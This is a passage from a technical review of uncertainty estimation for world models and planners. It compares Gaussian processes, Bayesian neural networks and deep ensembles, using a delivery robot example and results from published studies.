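The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows $B$. In the example with the bump, the observation at 0 is consistent with a norm of 0.033, but the true norm is 90 times that. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that finite data can in general only underestimate the norm. Much of this work comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a controller by trying settings predicted to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers cannot currently derive a norm bound from what they reasonably know about a system. A bound that is too small can easily lead to safety violations, and one that is too large can stop the algorithm from exploring because no new setting counts as safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025)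 calls the need for a known bound "a severe limitation". *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Any such proof must rest on further assumptions about the function, because the data alone can't exclude a tall bump where there are no observations.

### Data that settle the question everywhere

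The squared-exponential kernel at least makes uncertainty rise with distance from a single observation. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show that Bayes' rule does not require this. Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, functions $g$ and $h$ that differ at every input. The data come from $g$ over a limited range. Once the data rule out $h$, no uncertainty remains inside or outside that range.

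Suppose two theories of braking, $g$ and $h$, predict slides that differ by 30 cm at a speed the delivery robot has never tried. If the theories start out equally probable, the standard deviation at that speed is 15 cm. If each measurement at low speed is ten times as likely under $g$ as under $h$, three measurements reduce the probability of $h$ to about 1 in 1,000 and the standard deviation at the untried speed to 0.9 cm. This small standard deviation is justified if $g$ is true, because the robot can extrapolate from the correct law, but if neither theory is true, the standard deviation can be just as small while the prediction is badly wrong.

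Even the squared-exponential kernel can behave like this. All the functions in its space are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. As $n$ noiseless observations move closer together around 0, the variance at $x$ approaches the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $x^2$ is at least $n$. With $n=1$ this is the formula from the first example. At $x=3$ the variance falls from 0.9999 with one observation to 0.41 with 10 and 0.001 with 20, although all the observations are near 0. The effect requires extremely precise measurements, so it is much weaker with realistic noise, but here too the prior allows a few closely spaced values to largely determine the function far away.

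### What neural networks assume about functions

With suitably scaled weight priors, a Bayesian neural network for regression converges to a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The posterior then has an exact formula. D'Angelo and Henning used this formula to study the networks' uncertainty, so approximation error could not explain their results.

The kernel of such a process depends on the network's activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. According to D'Angelo and Henning, the squared-exponential kernel behaves well because its prior variance is the same everywhere and its measure of similarity depends only on the distance between two inputs. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the local density of the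 data. The ReLU kernel has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, wherever the data lie.

A ReLU network with one input and no biases (the constants that each layer normally adds) is an extreme example. Doubling a positive input doubles the output, so the network's output for positive inputs is a straight line from the origin. One noiseless observation at $x=1$ determines that line, so the posterior variance is zero even at $x=1{,}000$. The observation doesn't change the predictions for negative inputs, even at $x=-0.01$. Networks with biases are more flexible, but they still favor certain kinds of extrapolation.

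D'Angelo and Henning used a dataset with two clusters of points in a plane. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With an infinitely wide ReLU network, uncertainty followed the clusters much less closely. A network with cosine activations behaved like the squared-exponential kernel. With a network built from Gaussian bumps, there was uncertainty around the data, but it faded further out, where functions drawn from the prior vary little. They sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found similar patterns at moderate widths. The prior over weights also mattered, since two choices of prior variance for the same network both fitted the data but gave very different uncertainty away from it.

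These experiments are small. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in a workshop paper on the same question, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that their results cover only low-dimensional problems. The longer paper adds an image experiment, in which an infinitely wide ReLU network learns to tell two handwritten digits apart. The highest uncertainty for any digit was much higher than the lowest for any picture of clothing, so no uncertainty threshold separates the two groups perfectly. But comparing two extremes gives only weak evidence about how a typical digit compares with a typical picture of clothing.

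D'Angelo and Henning also argue that generalising well can conflict with being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. They compared a periodic kernel with a squared-exponential kernel on data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld data, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, though with wide error margins. But its uncertainty did not rise away from the data, because it requires inputs one period apart to have the same output. If the period is 5, a noiseless observation at 0 leaves no uncertainty at 5, 10 or 1,000.

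The example shows that generalising conflicts with detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that generalising conflicts with tracking error. If the pattern continues, the prediction at 1,000 is correct, the low uncertainty there is appropriate, and a planner that avoided the region would reject good plans needlessly. If the pattern stops where the data stop, the same prior produces confident errors. The data fit both cases equally well, so the designer has to use knowledge of the environment to decide between them.

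### Inputs that never varied in training

Recordings of a robot often contain a sensor reading that never changed. Suppose the delivery robot has an oil sensor that read 0 on every training run. A linear model predicts the stopping distance in centimetres as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ depends on the speed and $x_2$ is the oil reading. Because $x_2$ was always 0 in training, the data contain no information about $w_2$. The true value of $w_2$ is 3, and the sensor reads 2 in the test, so the oil adds 6 cm. The table covers the case where every method has learned $w_1$ correctly.

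| Method | Values of $w_2$ | Standard deviation (cm) | Error of the mean (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 in every member | 0 | 6 |
| Ensemble without weight decay, initial weights with standard deviation 0.1 | Random initial values | About 0.2 | About 6 |
| Exact posterior, prior with mean 0 and variance 1 | Spread as in the prior | 2 | 6 |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include. It gradually pulls $w_2$ to zero in every member, because no data pull the other way. The members then agree exactly and are all wrong by 6 cm. Without weight decay, nothing changes $w_2$ during training, so each member keeps its own random starting value and the members disagree. But the size of this disagreement depends on how the programmer initialised the networks, not on the effect of oil. If weight decay is weak or training is short, the result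 lies in between.

The posterior is much better at detection, since its standard deviation rises from 0 to 2 cm as soon as the oil sensor gives an unfamiliar reading. That is still too small, because the 6 cm error is three standard deviations. If a worst-case planner drew five models from this posterior, there would be only a 0.7% chance that any of them predicted at least 6 cm of extra sliding. The earlier bound applies here too. In the function space of a linear model, the norm is the length of the weight vector, which is at least 3, and 3 times the standard deviation of 2 cm equals the 6 cm error.

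Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the same mechanism in image classifiers, where it made predictions worse. They proved that if a weight has an independent prior and its input is always zero in training, its posterior is identical to its prior. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge are black (0) in every training image. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weights on those pixels to zero. When fog or noise brightens the pixels in a test image, the ordinary network ignores them, but each network sampled from the Bayesian posterior multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

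The loss of accuracy can be large. On a set of small colour photographs, a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network on clean images, but after heavy pixelation its accuracy was 44% and the ordinary network's was 69%. The extra spread doesn't affect accuracy in a linear model, because the posterior's average prediction equals that of the single best fit, but in a ReLU network random inputs to the later layers also shift the average.

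Izmailov and colleagues give a more general explanation that also applies to pixelation, which doesn't work by brightening black borders. Any weighted sum of inputs that is constant throughout the training data acts like a black pixel. If two of a robot's sensors always agreed during training, for example, their difference was always zero. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, the relevant sums are those within small patches. Izmailov and colleagues' experiment on digit images is good evidence for this explanation. They added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, which reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but not the ordinary network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

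To fix this, they propose a prior that gives weights little variance along directions in which the data hardly vary. It improved accuracy on most of the corruptions they tried. In a safety check, however, this prior would also remove most of the disagreement about the oil sensor. A model can safely ignore brightness at the edge of an image when classifying digits, but oil does change how far a robot slides. In both cases the input never varied in training, so one cannot tell from the data whether it matters.

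The deep ensembles in these experiments were more robust than the Bayesian networks because each member is an ordinary network that has learned to ignore unused inputs. The ensemble in the table does not respond to oil for the same reason. The deep ensembles' greater accuracy under such changes is therefore not evidence that their members disagree more when an unused input begins to matter.

### Gaps between clusters of data

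Approximations that need less compute can lose uncertainty that the exact posterior has. This can happen where there is a gap in the training data, such as when a robot has recordings at walking pace and at full speed but none in between. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, on such gaps. The method did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on versions of them whose test data lay between clusters of training data.

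*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field inference limit the uncertainty between clusters of data, however the network is trained. Suppose two clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, however far apart, and the standard deviation is 0.1 at each. With Monte Carlo dropout, the standard deviation at any point between them is at most 0.1. With mean-field inference, the variance at a point between them that is closer to the origin than either cluster is at most the sum of the variances at the clusters, so the standard deviation there is at most 0.14.

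The proof for dropout is short. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the first layer is fixed, and the output is a sum of hidden units $\psi(a_i(x))$ with independent random weights $w_i$ and a bias $b$. The variance of the output is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and $\psi$ is the ReLU. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of convex terms is also convex. An exact posterior keeps the correlations between weights that mean-field inference and dropout discard, and negative correlations can make the terms cancel at the two clusters but not between them.

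Foong and colleagues compared four methods on a dataset with two clusters to check that the approximation was at fault. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the equivalent infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no more uncertainty in the gap than near the data.

The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of predictions and uncertainty. But when they trained deeper networks in the usual way, overconfidence in the gap often persisted. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more optimistic about the same theorem and reports that mean-field networks became better at showing uncertainty in gaps as they got deeper, though not as fully as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Both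 papers agree that a good solution exists but disagree about how often training finds it. Since this seems to vary from case to case, anyone who relies on such a network should test it by withholding data from the middle of the range.

### Recent comparisons with ensembles

Later approximations are designed to restore some of the missing correlations. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and places independent Gaussians on their entries, so weights that share an entry vary together. The paper compares this low-rank method with mean-field inference and with ensembles of five networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance.

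| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Mean-field | Low-rank | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care records: adults, newborns | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Air pollution and weather: Beijing, Guangzhou | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Text: film reviews, news | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

The low-rank method had a higher average score than the other Bayesian method on all three tasks, and the ensemble beat both on two of them. Results varied a lot between runs, especially on the medical data, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. None of the methods came close to perfect detection, even though Guangzhou's climate is very different from Beijing's.

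On the air pollution task, the ensemble had the smallest average error and the best detection, but its intervals contained only 31% of the true outcomes in Beijing. Mean-field inference and the low-rank method both covered 79%, but mean-field detection was no better than chance. Toure and Stephens also ran a test closer to ranking, in which they discarded the 20% of forecasts with the highest uncertainty. The low-rank method's average error on the rest fell by 17.4%, the largest improvement of any method they compared.

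Detection failed more completely in a simpler setting. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained six methods to separate two overlapping classes of points in a plane. Most of the points lay within 30 units of the centre, and the tests for unfamiliar inputs used points about 100 and 850 units away. At those distances, ReLU ensembles and dropout networks assigned one class a probability of almost 1, nearly always with uncertainty close to 0. A Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty. Replacing ReLU with a bounded activation function sometimes helped the ensembles, but not consistently. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their three artificial datasets.

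Their result depends partly on the task being classification. Far from the data, a ReLU network's raw output grows linearly, and a final step squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1. If two members have raw outputs of 50 and 80, both probabilities equal 1 to more than 20 decimal places, so the disagreement disappears. The same would happen in a world model that predicts the probability of a collision, and a planner that uses only the spread of those probabilities would not detect the disagreement. A world model that predicts positions has no such final step, so the same two members would differ by 30 units.

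The Gaussian process's uncertainty cannot exceed its prior variance, which Grefsrud and colleagues, like most users, fitted to the data. In an extra test, they gave the two classes identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. As they added data, the fitted prior variance shrank towards zero, and the uncertainty vanished even far from the training data.

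## How all members can share the same error

In the earlier delivery robot example, five ensemble members trained only on dry floors were all wrong by about 29 cm on an oily floor, but disagreed no more than they did on a dry one. Members usually differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data, so an error that comes from anything else in their training tends to appear in all of them.

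### Which errors make the members disagree

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows which of these an ordinary deep ensemble's spread can reflect. "Regularisation" means any penalty or restriction that favours simpler functions, such as weight decay.

| Source | What goes wrong | Do the members disagree? |
|---|---|---|
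| Approximation error | No setting of the weights computes the true function | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the average trained network away from the best available one | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of recordings would have produced a different network | Not if all members use the same recordings |
| Procedural uncertainty | Different starting weights and data orders produce different networks | Yes |
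| Distribution shift | The robot meets conditions unlike those in the recordings | Only if the members extrapolate differently |

Approximation error and estimation bias both separate the average trained network from the truth. An ensemble's spread measures how far its members lie from their own average, so adding members does not reveal either error. Since large networks can approximate almost any function, Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets.

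The problem appears in an artificial regression task with one input $x$ between 0 and 1. The true curve is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$. To the left of $x=0.4$ the curve goes through more than seven full cycles with little noise, and to the right it is smooth but noisy. An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the rapid cycles on the left because of regularisation. All ten made a similar error there, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The aleatoric estimate was far too high for data with so little noise.

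This happens because training matches the variance output to the average squared error, which includes any bias. Suppose regularisation makes every member of the robot's ensemble predict 40 cm on a rough floor, where the true average is 46 cm and the noise variance is 9. Each member then learns a variance of $9 + 6^2 = 45$. The total is right, but all of it appears as noise. A planner that uses the total variance would leave a sensible margin on this floor, but one that uses only disagreement would not.

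Jiménez and colleagues also checked how much of the variance the ensemble captures. They drew 20 new datasets from the same artificial process and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of the ensemble, which was trained on only one dataset. Other methods also underestimated the variance, including ensembles that, like PETS, resample the data for each member. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

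Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to ensembles. They split epistemic uncertainty into a part from data sampling and a part from randomness in training. In their classification experiments, the part from training randomness was usually larger, and a deep ensemble captured it. But their theory assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly, which rules out approximation error. Their result suggests that ensembles capture most of the variance on such tasks, but it doesn't address bias.

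### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose that, across many inputs, each member's error has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. One can think of each error as a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ plus an individual part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $M$ members divides only the variance of the individual part by $M$. The shared part cancels when one subtracts the members' mean, so it adds nothing to the spread. Therefore

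$$\text{expected squared error of the mean} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{expected spread} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With five members and $\rho=0.8$, the squared error is $0.84\sigma^2$ and the spread is $0.20\sigma^2$. (This spread divides the sum of squared deviations by $M-1$. Dividing by $M$, as in the ambiguity decomposition, gives $0.16\sigma^2$, which together with $0.84\sigma^2$ makes up a member's average squared error of $\sigma^2$.)

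The table gives errors and spreads in units of $\sigma^2$. Its last column assumes that the errors are in the value of a plan and are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Squared error, 5 members | Squared error, 50 members | Expected spread | Chance that all 5 overrate a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 29% |

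If the members' errors are independent, the spread is larger than the squared error of the mean, so a planner that relies on it is too cautious. With five members, the spread equals the squared error at a correlation of 0.44 and understates it at higher correlations. Worst-case planning fails when every member overrates the chosen plan. At a correlation of 0.8, this happens for 29% of randomly drawn plans with five members and 14% with 50.

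The spread can still rank errors when the correlation is high. If $\rho$ is 0.8 everywhere, the spread and the error rise and fall together, and multiplying the standard deviation by about 2 corrects the scale. Ranking fails if the correlation is higher on some inputs than on others. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.2 on familiar floors, and $\sigma^2$ is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.9 on oil. For five members, the spread falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as the robot drives onto the oil, while the squared error of the mean rises from 0.36 to 3.68.

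One cannot estimate the error that members share from their predictions alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of AI judges that score another model's answers: without an external reference or further assumptions, one cannot detect an error all the judges share from their scores and disagreement. Researchers therefore measure the correlation between members' errors on tasks with known answers.

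The correlations in language models are high. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations between 0.70 and 0.95 on questions that ask for order-of-magnitude estimates. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. These models differ in more ways than the members of a typical ensemble do, which suggests that changing only the starting weights may not be enough to make errors independent. But they are not world models, so the figures may not carry over to robots.

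*Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate people's answers in different countries, and found that all the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country. Disagreement among the simulators therefore predicted errors in the difference between two estimates better than errors in the estimates themselves. A planner could benefit in the same way, because an error that adds 5 points to the value of every plan doesn't change which plan is best. But a constant error does matter when the planner has to meet a fixed limit, such as stopping a robot within 50 cm.

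### Common data and its gaps

The most obvious way for members to share an error is to share training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at input 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the outcome always equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. No amount of data at input 0 reduces uncertainty about the hidden bit, but one observation at input 1 reveals it.

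More recordings of dry floors also don't help a model learn how much grip oil leaves. If one run in 10,000 crosses an oily floor, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of including no oil. Young proves more generally that the data are almost useless for learning about a missing region until the number of samples is roughly one divided by the fraction that comes from that region. Resampling the recordings for each member can't help either, since every resampled dataset has the same gap.

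In Young's example, the exact Bayesian posterior is fully uncertain about input 1, as it should be. An ensemble's behavior there depends on how its members learn. Some networks are trained on many related tasks to make the best prediction from a short record of a new one. Each such network would learn to give a probability of 50% at input 1. The members would then agree exactly, and the usual formula would count all of the uncertainty as noise. In one of Young's experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. A planner could still detect the uncertainty at input 1 from the whole predicted distribution, but not from disagreement alone.

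Young also analyses ensemble members that train on one fixed dataset until they fit it exactly. As with the robot's oil sensor, how much they disagree in a gap in the data depends on the scale of their starting weights, not on the real error.

### A preference for the same simple features

Members can also share an error even when the data contain enough information to avoid it. Suppose every slippery floor in the robot's recordings had both a yellow warning sign and a faint sheen. Either clue predicts a long slide, but the sign is much easier to learn. If every member learns only the sign, they will all predict good grip on an oily floor without one.

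In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on a dataset with 50 features, each sufficient for perfect classification. A single cut-off on one feature separated the two classes, but on each of the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed four cut-offs. The trained networks used only the simple feature. They still classified perfectly when Shah and colleagues scrambled all 49 complex features, but fell to chance when the simple one was scrambled. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with those alone once the simple one was removed.

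Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%, but the networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95%.

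Ensembles of independently trained networks reduced the problem somewhat but still ignored every complex feature. Mixing architectures may not help much either. Three quite different kinds of network were vulnerable to essentially the same small change to the input, because they all depended on the same feature. For networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that training on a simplified dataset leads to this preference for simple features, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) developed a more general definition and theory in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

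This is strong evidence that independent training runs can all miss the same useful information, but weaker evidence about how often they do, because Shah and colleagues designed the datasets to contrast simple and complex features sharply. A world model that predicts many quantities at once may also need some of the complex features for other predictions, which would make them harder to ignore.

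### Shared trunks and pretrained encoders

Training five large networks takes five times as much compute as training one, so engineers often train a single trunk and attach several small heads to it, each acting as an ensemble member. In a latent world model, the trunk may be a pretrained encoder, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features.

If the encoder gives an oily floor and a dry floor the same features, each head receives the same input for both, so the heads' predictions and their disagreement are also the same. Adding heads or training them differently can't change this, because the encoder has already discarded the information about oil.

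Ensemble members that share only part of their training show a milder version of the same effect. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained ensembles of small language models that began as one model and then branched, each continuing with a different order of data. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer that the problem also limits LoRA ensembles, whose members are small sets of weights added to the same pretrained model.

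### When every available model is wrong

Exact Bayesian inference is also subject to shared error. If the prior gives no probability to the true model, more data cannot make the posterior converge to it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates instead on the available models closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the true model's log-probability for the data exceeds the candidate's.

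Suppose the robot's true stopping distance is $10v^2$ cm at a speed of $v$ metres per second, but every candidate model has the form $wv$, with normally distributed noise of 10 cm. The training speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres per second. The best-fitting value of $w$ is about 23, so the model predicts 115 cm at 5 metres per second, where the true distance is 250 cm.

| Training runs | Prediction at 5 m/s (cm) | Posterior standard deviation (cm) | Error (cm) |
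|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 115 | 2.4 | About 135 |
| 10,000 | About 115 | 0.24 | About 135 |

With a hundred times as much data, the posterior is ten times narrower but the prediction is no better. The narrow posterior correctly identifies the best-fitting straight line, but it doesn't show whether a straight line is a good model. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes a later theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart, under which the posterior also becomes Gaussian around the best wrong model.

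The braking example limits the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues that Bayesian inference over whole world models preserves disagreement wherever the data don't settle a question. In that example the data do settle which candidate fits best, so the remaining candidates agree with one another. A large neural network could represent the squared term and avoid this particular error. But it could still extrapolate badly above 3 metres per second, and regularisation could make every ensemble member do so in the same way.

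### Disagreement in larger networks

Larger networks in an ensemble can disagree less than smaller ones, even though they have more ways to fit the same data. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, varying the network size between ensembles. On the digits, larger networks disagreed less for any given amount of data. On the photographs, disagreement was very low for large networks with few training images, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to be highest.

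The next experiment tested whether disagreement could distinguish the familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. Large networks trained on many images did well. But large networks trained on few images, and small networks trained on many, had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, because they disagreed less about the house numbers than about the familiar photographs. On the digit task, average disagreement was always higher for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones, so the failure depends on the task.

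Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests an explanation: a wide network may average many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks would be like an ensemble in which each member is already an average of several networks. Kirsch tested the effect of such averaging by dividing 24 trained image classifiers into groups and averaging the predictions within each group. The group averages disagreed less when the groups were larger, and the ability to detect unfamiliar images also fell slightly.

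As a test, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, choosing them to be accurate but different from one another. They disagreed nearly as much as the members of an ordinary ensemble of wide networks. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the explanation but does not prove it. In Kirsch's experiments on digits, wider networks disagreed less but detected unfamiliar pictures slightly better. So disagreement can shrink overall and still be larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

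Less disagreement between larger models is a sign of overconfidence only if their error has shrunk by a smaller percentage. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the average language model's avoidable loss into the part that an ensemble removes, which is their measure of disagreement, and the part that remains in the ensemble's prediction. In their Qwen models, making the networks ten times larger reduced disagreement by about 24% and the remaining loss by about 47%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. These figures depend on an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, but they found similar trends with another method.

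### Architectures that make the members agree

Low disagreement can also come from the type of network. A graph neural network represents data as nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds, and repeatedly mixes each node's information with its neighbours'. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of these networks on eight datasets and found little disagreement on any of them. In classification, an ensemble gave the true answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%. Most of the regression gain came from better average predictions, since results on two of the three regression datasets hardly changed when Vieira and colleagues replaced the ensemble's variance with one randomly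 chosen member's.

The ensemble failed badly on a dataset of traffic speeds in a road network. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which penalises both wrong predictions and wrong uncertainty estimates, so lower is better.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The same prediction and uncertainty for every road | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 |
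| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant guess did, so its poor score came from overconfidence.

Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement by the mixing between neighbours. If all members fit the labelled nodes and their predictions change little from one node to the next, they have little room to disagree in between. For members that fit the labels exactly, they prove that

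$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}[f(v)] \le \frac{E - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

The sum runs over all nodes $v$. $E$ is an upper limit on the expected sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions, $E_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum for predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to the labelled ones. In a chain of three nodes with both ends labelled 0, $E_{\min}$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 2, so the variance at the middle node can't exceed $E/2$.

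The bound doesn't involve the true values at the unlabelled nodes. Close agreement between members may be justified if speeds change smoothly along roads. But if there is an accident on one stretch of road, smooth predictions will miss its effect on speed and the members will still agree. Smoothing alone does not explain the ensemble's failure, because the Bayesian graph network used the same type of architecture and did much better.

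### Evidence that members find different solutions

The strongest argument for deep ensembles is that different starting weights lead to different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared image classifiers from separate training runs with variants sampled around a single run by dropout and several other methods. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's even when their weights were quite different. Networks from separate runs disagreed much more at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider on harder tasks with more powerful networks.

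These results show that separate runs are much better than variants of one run, but different functions can still share most of their errors. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of images, and both are wrong on 6%. Then 60% of each classifier's errors are on images the other also gets wrong, even though the two disagree on at least 8% of images.

Ensembles also did well in early tests on changed data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of classifiers, testing accuracy and calibration as the data moved away from the training distribution. According to Fort and colleagues, the advantage of ensembles over approximate Bayesian networks was clearest after such a shift. Many researchers attributed this advantage to ensemble members disagreeing more on unfamiliar images.

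Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested that explanation on 13 ensembles of image classifiers. The members disagreed more on shifted images, but each was also less confident there. The researchers therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally confident on average. Disagreement was then almost the same, and the differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. They also found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and calibration, and that it tended to improve on the same images as the ensemble did.

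The benchmark results are good evidence that ensembles improve predictions after a shift, but little evidence that disagreement adds a separate warning. The shifts that Abe and colleagues studied were fairly mild, with the same classes of objects in images from another source or with added blur or noise. Their finding also may not carry over to world models that predict positions or speeds. A single classifier gives some warning because its confidence drops on many shifted images. A regression network's variance output can take any value on inputs unlike its training data, so a world model of that kind may have to rely on disagreement for a warning.

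## Tests on models that predict robot states

The best evidence that ensemble disagreement grows where world models are wrong comes from models that predict a robot's joint angles and speeds directly. These states are small (45 numbers for the four-legged robot discussed below), and researchers can check every prediction against recordings from the robot.

PETS showed in 2018 that an ensemble of this kind can support planning, but disagreement affects its plans only indirectly. In the variant that later methods commonly use, a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts each step. Where the members disagree, the simulated copies of the robot spread apart, but the rollout continues, and its later steps may look nothing like what the robot would do. Newer methods stop the rollout when the members disagree.

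### Stopping rollouts where the members disagree

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduced MACURA, a modification of MBPO. MBPO trains a policy on short model rollouts that start from recorded states. It lengthens these rollouts on a fixed schedule, regardless of how accurate the model is in a given state. MACURA computes a disagreement score after every predicted step. If the score reaches a threshold, it ends the rollout and discards that step.

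The score is the average, over all pairs of members, of a distance between their predicted Gaussians. If two members predict means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the distance is

$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

For the delivery robot in the earlier table, the score is 0.07 on the dry floor and 6.25 on the oily one, with the variances rounded to 9 and 10 respectively. The formula divides by the predicted noise, so the score can be too low on an unfamiliar input if all members output a variance that is much too large.

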